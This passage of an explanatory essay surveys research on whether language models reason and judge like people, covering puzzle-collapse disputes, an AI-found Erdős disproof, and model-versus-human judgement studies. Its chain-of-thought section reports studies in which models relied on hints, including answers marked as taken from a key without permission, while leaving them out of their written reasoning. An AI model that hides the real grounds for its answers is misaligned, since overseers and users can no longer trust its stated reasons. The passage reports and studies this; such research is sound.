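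Chains of thought tend to grow longer under this training because models reach the right answer more often when they check their work, find a mistake and start again than when they stick with their first idea. Models can learn to do this without written examples to copy. But a program that marks only the final answer rewards sound steps, padding and irrelevant text equally. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write chains of thought that match how they reach their answers.

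### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted to know whether reasoning models had acquired a general ability to solve problems. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote simulators that checked every move. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the left peg to the right one, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt included a solution for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest:

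| Move | Left peg (bottom to top) | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | | | 3, 2, 1 |

With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

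Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its standard counterpart. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that size the reasoning models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

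Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the collapse on the design of the tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, where Apple marked models as failing unsolvable puzzles. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people has a solution only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k - 1$. Apple's boat held three people, which allows at most five pairs, but the tests included puzzles with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from the revised version of their paper. They pointed out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which take only 11 moves to solve, so the mistake does not explain the collapse.

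Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room for their answers, or stopped early to avoid running out. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping to save space would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. In a small test, Lawsen found that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, which suggests that they had learned the procedure even if they could not carry it out move by move.

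Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation for this gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. To make each move, a model has to pick out the relevant earlier tokens from many similar ones, and it does this with slight errors. They argue that these errors build up until one of them produces a wrong token. If $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ the noise per token and $q$ the number of plausible directions for an error, they predict an accuracy of

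$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ the incomplete gamma function. With $q = 2$ this simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model has used the same method throughout.

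They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fit most of the results closely but failed completely in one case. An accumulation of slips seems the best explanation for Tower of Hanoi, where the difficulty is repeating a simple step without error. A person writing out 255 moves would probably make mistakes too. Slips explain less about River Crossing, where the model has to search for a plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few of them in training. If that is right, the model's success depends on how familiar the puzzle is, which is a more serious objection than accumulated slips.

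There is less evidence about newer models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. No published test supports this claim, which comes from a company that sells such models, and Bubeck also said it would be interesting to revisit the results. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two frontier models still collapsed on deep circuit problems when they had no tools, though running code helped a great deal. Newer models can probably handle longer problems than the models of 2025 could, but the limit remains on some kinds of task.

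### An open problem solved, and simple ones failed

The strongest evidence that models can reason comes from mathematics. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A line of points gives $n - 1$ pairs and a square grid about $2n$. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for a constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved that for infinitely many values of $n$ some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

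Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, whose symmetries produce many more pairs of points one unit apart. OpenAI says the model was built for general use and that no scaffolding led it through a search for proof strategies. Bubeck indicated to Quanta that it had not used Lean, a program that checks proofs, so by these accounts the model produced the proof alone.

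A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof, so we know the argument is sound. This is much better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer on a multiple-choice test, because a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, and the model could not have copied this one. Some of the same mathematicians have reservations about the proof's originality. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one calls the achievement "surprising and impressive" but notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. The problem was hard partly because solving it meant spending serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed. But human mathematicians also make discoveries by applying known tools where nobody had thought to use them, so the lack of new tools is a weak reason to deny that the model reasoned.

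The proof is less informative about how reliable the model is and how it found the proof. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and we cannot infer from one success how often it fails. Outsiders also cannot study the model's original steps, because OpenAI released only an abridged chain of thought. Quanta Magazine describes it as a rewritten summary that two experts produced with another OpenAI model.

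*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a different system that has since reached a similar idea. The system ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a harness with many agents and no internet access, and after 15 rounds it had written a 22-page draft built on the same central approach. The harness carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, so the draft is weaker evidence about the model on its own.

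Models also fail at much easier things. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey these failures and distinguish fundamental ones, which come from a model's design or training and appear in many tasks, from limitations in particular areas such as social reasoning. They also describe failures of robustness, in which a model's performance changes with details that should not matter. Their examples include:

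- **Reversal:** A model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot infer "B is A".
- **Composition:** A model knows two facts, or can solve two problems separately, but fails when a question requires combining them.
- **Arithmetic:** Models get worse at multiplication as the numbers get longer. They can find the first digit of a product more easily than the last, although the last digit of 4,817 × 326 depends only on 7 × 6.
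- **Irrelevant changes:** Performance drops when researchers rename the people in a word problem or reorder the options in a multiple-choice question.

Much of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones have probably overcome some of the failures. The tests that make irrelevant changes to a question are the most useful for judging whether a model's process is sound, because they work like rewording the refund complaint. A model that fails them had an unsound process even if it got the original question right. Quanta reports that Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found something similar with visual puzzles, where reasoning models did very well by using surface-level shortcuts.

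### Whether the written steps are the real grounds

Even when a model's written steps are sound, they may have had little to do with its answer. Researchers test this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested several cues, including example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

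In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to reasoning models. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they inferred that the hint had changed its answer and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later version of the experiment, gives their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to use such hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

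Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. For R1 it was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than before, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

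The results also depend on the scoring method. Young's alternative method first searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
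| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude had to decide whether the chain of thought relied on it. The large gap for this hint probably means that models often mention the professor and then present the answer as their own conclusion. Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, but metadata has the lowest rate in both the phrase search and the panel's results.

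Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to mention a hint.

This matters for decisions like the refund. Suppose the context had included a note that the supervisor dislikes late claims. A model might refuse the refund because of the note but cite only the deadline, and the customer would argue about the deadline in her appeal.

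If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its stated grounds are incomplete, but mentioning the hint does not show that the model used the other steps it wrote. Removing or replacing steps tests this more directly. In a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, also described in Quanta Magazine, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The remaining steps affected the answers, so these models were reasoning by the working definition.

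Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. He suspects that the intermediate text mainly helps the model retrieve something close to the right answer, much as people mumble to jog their memory. This could explain why empty or irrelevant text sometimes works. It is harder to explain the unit distance proof this way, because there was no existing proof to retrieve, although Kambhampati would say that a model can combine pieces of arguments it has seen. Researchers warn that findings from small open models may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

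### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for the steps in the network itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation didn't match the process the researchers had traced.

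In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for ideas that a model represents internally without writing them down. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The tool measures how activity inside the network affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call these representations the J-space and find them in a band of middle layers.

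If "France" is active in the J-space, the model can go on to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more demanding abilities. This is better evidence of how the model reasons than a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the intermediate representations and saw the results change. It also means that a model can take a step without writing it down, so a step missing from the text wasn't necessarily skipped.

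Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately, drawing on a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) explains that the two discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. What matters for reasoning is that the representations affect the answer, whether or not the model is conscious of them. A greater limitation is that the lens picks out concepts that the model could put into words, so it might miss a step like the rough estimate in the addition, which affected the answer but did not appear in the model's explanation.

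## Model and human judgements on the same cases

Suppose 100 claims clerks read the complaint about the cracked coffee machine, and 60 would refund the customer while 40 would refuse. A model reads the same file 100 times and refunds her every time. Its decision matches that of most clerks, but its answers don't show that the case was close, or that 40 clerks found the evidence too weak.

When researchers give people and models the same cases and conclude that the models are "like humans", they may mean that the models are as accurate as people, that they make the same errors, or that they decide on the same grounds. A model can be as accurate as a person but make different errors. In forecasting, for example, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.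 Suppose a person gives two events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, a model gives them 0.4 and 0.8, and both events happen. Each has an average score of 0.20, so they are equally accurate, but the person's larger error is on the second event and the model's is on the first.

Models and people can make the same error on a logic puzzle for different reasons. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The argument is invalid, which is obvious when "mice" replaces "roses", but it looks sound because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias. A model that accepted the argument about roses and rejected the one about mice would make the same error as people, but perhaps for a different reason, such as "roses are flowers" appearing so often in its training text.

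### What a rate of agreement leaves out

Three ways of answering the refund case give these results:

| Who answers | Matches the majority verdict | Agrees with a clerk picked at random | Share of refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always refunds | Always | 60% | 100% |
| A model that refunds in 60% of its runs | In 60% of runs | 52% | 60% |
| Another clerk picked at random | 60% of the time | About 52% | 60% across all clerks |

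The 52% is the chance that two clerks both refund plus the chance that they both refuse, $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$. The model that always refunds therefore agrees with clerks more often than they agree with each other, but its answers don't reflect their disagreement. A shop that wants to treat customers alike might prefer that model, while a psychologist who wants to use models in place of survey participants would need answers that vary as people's do.

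Raising a model's temperature can make its answers vary, but not necessarily in the way that people's judgements vary. A clerk who refuses a file because she sets a high bar for evidence would probably refuse it again tomorrow. A model that refuses the same file in 40 runs out of 100 may just be drawing at random between two answers. To find out whether it varies as people do, researchers would have to check whether its refusals reflect a consistent standard of evidence across many cases.

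Medical schools use script concordance tests, which allow for disagreement among experts. A student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, receives a new finding, and rates how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. A panel of doctors answers the same question, and each answer earns credit according to how many doctors chose it. If six doctors out of ten choose "somewhat more likely", three "much more likely" and one "no change", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. This is fairer than accepting a single correct answer, but someone who always gave the panel's most popular answer would still get a perfect score. The score alone therefore cannot show that a model handles uncertainty as the panel does.

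### Models that mark expert work

Many benchmarks now use a model to grade other models' answers, so their designers have reason to compare its grades with those of human experts. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model had graded.

 On the one question with fixed categories, grader and experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.452. Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

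$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If experts reverse 60 appeals out of 100 and a model reverses all 100, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.6 and kappa is zero. If chance agreement in *AppellateGen* was 50%, a kappa of 0.452 means that the grader and the experts agreed on about 36 of the 50 cases. This is moderate agreement on the scale statisticians commonly use, though the paper calls it "substantial agreement".

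For the other qualities, *AppellateGen* reports rank correlations from 0.453 for the facts to 0.770 for the verdict. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two graders place the work, so it would be a perfect 1 even if one grader gave every draft 50 points more than the other did.

Language models can mark much more leniently than human examiners. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The human examining committee marked their answers, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its context. The committee gave GPT-4.1's exam 37 points out of 100, while GPT-4o gave it 88. Almost all of the difference was in substance, where the committee gave 30 points and GPT-4o gave 80. For style they gave 7 and 8. GPT-4o also placed the best and worst exams only five points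 apart, whereas the committee put 29 points between GPT-4.1 and a model called Bielik. Even with the correct analysis, GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. It is an old model, and a newer one might mark more strictly.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a benchmark from September 2026, uses a better standard, the agreement between human experts. Five experts relabelled a sample of decisions by its graders, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, without seeing the graders' labels or knowing which model had written each answer. Agreement between graders and experts fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. This accounts for human disagreement only loosely, because a grader falls within the range if it does as well as the pair of experts who agreed least, out of ten pairs. Part of the graders' task was also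 to decide whether a formula matched the published one, which takes much less judgement than the refund case.

### Which news sites to trust

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each call gave a model the text of one homepage, without tools, examples or a definition of "reliable".

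The researchers compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets on criteria such as editorial standards, corrections and ownership. NewsGuard's raters had more information, since a homepage may not reveal who owns an outlet or how it corrects mistakes. The models still flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

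The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect the cause is training data in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than partisan preferences. The models may therefore mistake legitimate conservative journalism for unreliable content. A single figure for overall agreement would not show this political skew.

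The models did almost as well when they were given only a site's address. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. F1 combines the share of sites in a category, reliable or unreliable, that a model identifies with how often it is right when it assigns a site to that category.

This suggests the models relied heavily on what they already associated with the outlet's name. People do this too, and a good reputation is real evidence. But reputation doesn't help with a new site, and it misleads when an established one changes owners.

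*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presents models with conflicting facts that are equally plausible, so that only the standing of the source gives them a reason to prefer one. It does not test people, so it cannot show whether a newspaper's name sways models more than it sways human readers.

Loru and colleagues included people in a second experiment. Fifty participants without professional training chose five of six criteria for judging a news site, ranked them, browsed the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. A system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. One agent chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five each assessed one criterion, and a last one combined their findings. The experiment therefore compared people with a model in a harness. The participants browsed the sites while the agents received text files, so they had similar but not identical information.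 The system could assess 27 of the 37 Italian outlets that people rated, because some sites blocked its requests.

The system rated 77% of the outlets that participants trusted as unreliable. It agreed with participants about the outlets they considered unreliable, but this is weak evidence of similar judgement, because a program that labelled every outlet unreliable would also agree. The participants were not a good standard of accuracy either, since they rated outlets reliable about equally often whether NewsGuard classed them as reliable or unreliable. Matching the participants would therefore have made the system more humanlike but no better at the task.

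People and Gemini both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini then favoured transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while people cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that people probably reached their ranking by understanding the content, and that the model reached its own through associations between words. An article in Scientific American goes further, saying that models match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The rankings show that people and Gemini gave different reasons, but they are the same kind of evidence for both, so they can't show that one understood the content and the other didn't. Changing a site's ownership statement and asking for a new verdict would test whether either used the criterion it named. Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on this study, also co-wrote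 the argument about seven differences between people and models, but these rankings are not enough to establish it.

### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to emulate people's decisions in moral dilemmas or advise on them. In one experiment, also described in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

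A second experiment, with 490 people, found the same thing. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o, unlike people, tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. For example, a model might be asked about a nurse who sees a colleague make a mistake. If it answers "no" to "Should she report it?" in 70% of runs, and "no" to "Should she keep quiet?" in 70% as well, the two figures add up to 140%. They would add up to 100% if the answers depended only on what she should do, so at least 40 points of the "no" answers must come from the wording.

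These two biases deserve different weight. A strong preference for inaction may be a moral view, since many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but reversing a verdict because the question has changed form is a mistake on any view. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in the models' answers to more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

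Even smaller changes can alter a model's moral verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier comparisons with people and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. If researchers give people and models exactly the same format, it may sway the model for reasons unrelated to morality. They can instead vary the format for the model and average its answers, but then the two groups no longer take the same test.

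*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, from January 2026, kept the original wording, options and rating scales for its main comparison and checked for format effects separately. It used ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through their websites at default settings, so it tested the chat products with whatever instructions and sampling settings the companies had chosen. When a product declined to answer on the grounds that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. The resulting answers show what the product chooses when told to, but not that it first declined, which may be the most important difference from the human participants.

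Explanations are limited evidence of the grounds for a judgement, because a convincing reason may not be the one that produced the answer, as with the unmentioned hints in chains of thought. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by models. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human justifications and favoured the models' in especially hard moral cases, despite a general bias against AI. So models can write reasons that people find at least as convincing as those written by other people.

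### Federal judges and a model that follows precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The original researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Posner and Saran describe the conditions for GPT-4o as nearly identical to those for the judges.

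Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4o most resembled law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

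A summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and the authors edited, concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The failure of a few prompts to change the behaviour doesn't show that, since further training might have changed it without altering the architecture. The comparison also includes few judges. If they were spread evenly, about eight decided each version, so one judge's vote would shift the result for that version by about 12 percentage points. Running GPT-4o thousands of times wouldn't make the estimate for judges any more precise.

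The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment. Human judges and models had to decide which state's law should govern a dispute over a car accident. The human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no such errors. The newer models were thus even more formalist than we might have expected from GPT-4o's results.

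The models' perfect score suggests superhuman accuracy only if every departure from the law is an error, as the experiment assumed. That assumption is reasonable where a firm rule decides which state's law applies. But some states use a flexible standard, and a judge who departs from its most obvious reading may be using the discretion it was meant to allow. Those are the cases that require judgement, as defined here. The models may therefore have applied rules flawlessly, or they may have treated a standard as though it were a rule.

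The same problem affects the war crimes case. If a defendant's character has no bearing on the appeal, the judges were biased and GPT-4o was right to ignore it. Posner tends to think experienced judges know when following the rules would lead to injustice, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that legal scholars have disputed for centuries. More data on how often each group follows precedent won't settle those questions.

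Comparing written opinions wouldn't reveal the grounds for a decision either. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives drive its decisions, but he also observes a gap between how judges make decisions and how they justify them in public. A judge moved by sympathy will still write an opinion about the law. Models learn from those opinions, which may be why they reproduce the official account of how judges decide so faithfully.

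### What ordinary readers would say

Some legal questions depend on how ordinary people use a word. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Dictionaries didn't settle the question, so he and his clerk asked ChatGPT. He reasoned that a model trained on so much everyday text might reflect how people use the word, but he would not let its answer decide the case.

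Carissa Chen, a fellow at Harvard Law School in 2024–25, tested whether models can serve as ordinary readers. Harvard Law School reports that she asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of interpretation in more than 800,000 queries, or about 500 per question for each model. The models' answers changed over time and with irrelevant context. For instance, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable.

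Chen concludes that models fail the test because a person would probably give the same answer six months later. That is plausible for tomatoes, but her experiments tested only models, and we cannot assume that people would be as consistent about trampolines. People can also be swayed by irrelevant influences. Her evidence shows that models are unstable, which is a good reason not to base a ruling on one query. To show that they are less stable than people, someone would have to ask the same people the same 100 questions twice.

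Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a model could give the same answer every time without reflecting how the relevant community uses a word. Similarly, surveying many cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun's surface might give very consistent results, but it would measure what they believe and not how hot the sun is. Chen suggests that agreement among many models might indicate a clear ordinary meaning, as with "Is a car a vehicle?" But models trained on much of the same text could also share a mistake, so their agreement still needs checking against people's answers.

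*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines whether AI can predict what ordinary people would judge reasonable, a standard many legal duties depend on. Predicting these judgements is a more modest aim than judging well, and agreement with people is the right test for it. The spread of judgements matters here too, because a court should know whether 95% of people would call a driver's conduct reasonable or only 55%. A model that always gives the majority's answer would not show the difference.

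### Biases larger and smaller than people's

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, published in August 2026, supports Cheung and colleagues' finding that models exaggerate human biases. In the study, GPT-4o inferred people's character from their faces. Its bias appeared larger than people's for judgements of competence, the only ones with comparable human data. The bias remained when the researchers replaced a choice between two options with a nine-point scale. But they had told the model to go with its instincts when unsure, which may have encouraged the bias, and they recommend further tests without that instruction.

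Other results go in the opposite direction. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves our opinion of a person's other qualities, and the virtuous victim effect, in which being wronged improves our opinion of a person's character. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect but more prone to the virtuous victim effect. Results also varied between models and between runs, and some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.

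| Tendency | Models compared with people | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas | Stronger | Cheung and colleagues |
| Answering "no" whatever it means | Present in most models, absent in people | Cheung and colleagues |
| Inferring competence from a face | Apparently stronger | *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* |
| Halo effect | Weaker | *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* |
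| Virtuous victim effect | Stronger | *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* |
| Sympathy for a defendant | Absent in GPT-4o, present in judges | Posner and Saran |

So models do not always amplify human biases, but they cannot be assumed to be neutral either. A court that replaced a judge with one of these models would exchange one set of biases for another. It would also apply the new set to every case, whereas the biases of different judges may partly cancel out across a court.

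A weaker bias does not always mean better decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people rely on mental shortcuts because they often work, and suggests keeping or dropping them based on how well they work in the real world. A shop clerk who trusts a claim more because the customer has always paid on time is arguably showing a halo effect. But if customers who pay on time also make fewer false claims, the shortcut helps her. To find out, the shop would need to know which claims were true, and most comparisons of bias have no such record.

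## What memory and context management contribute

A model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent remembers only what its harness puts back into the context. The refund took only four steps, so the harness could resend all of them each time. An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its context can hold, so the harness has to leave something out. In 2026, results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, showed that the choice of what to leave out can change a model's score more than the amount of reasoning the model does.

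### What each method loses

Resending the full history at every step loses nothing until the context is full, but the model soon has to read far more. If each step adds 4,000 tokens, the model reads 200,000 tokens at step 50 and about 5 million over all 50 steps. A fuller context can also make performance slightly worse, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

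When the conversation history no longer fits in the context window, the simplest solution is to drop the oldest messages, which engineers call rolling truncation. In a refund dispute with hundreds of messages, the customer's original account of the damage might be dropped first, and the model might have no record of having read it.

Another solution is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. This keeps something from every stage but loses details that seemed unimportant at the time. For example, a summary might include that the customer contacted the shop and got no reply, but omit the date she contacted it. That date would matter if someone later asked whether she had met the deadline.

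A harness can also let the model write its own notes as it works. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt. Notes are short and easy to inspect, but the model has to predict what will matter later. If it writes down a guess as a fact, it may treat the guess as settled from then on.

*PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, describes a harness that saves the agent's history to a log outside the context. The agent can search this log with text patterns or code. One agent wrote a script that replayed every logged action to check whether its theory of a game predicted the boards it had seen. An agent with only a summary could not have done this. The log keeps the whole history, but it helps only if the agent searches it and looks for the right thing.

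Harnesses also differ in whether they retain a reasoning model's private chain of thought between steps. If the shop's harness discarded it, the context at step 3 would show that the model had searched the contact log, but not which explanations it had ruled out. Retaining the reasoning keeps the model from working through those explanations again, though it could also carry an early mistake into later steps.

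### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on another harness, ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for ARC Prize's own evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions.

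*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by how many actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for each level, $h_l$, at the median number of actions among people playing for the first time. An agent that completes the level in $a_l$ actions scores

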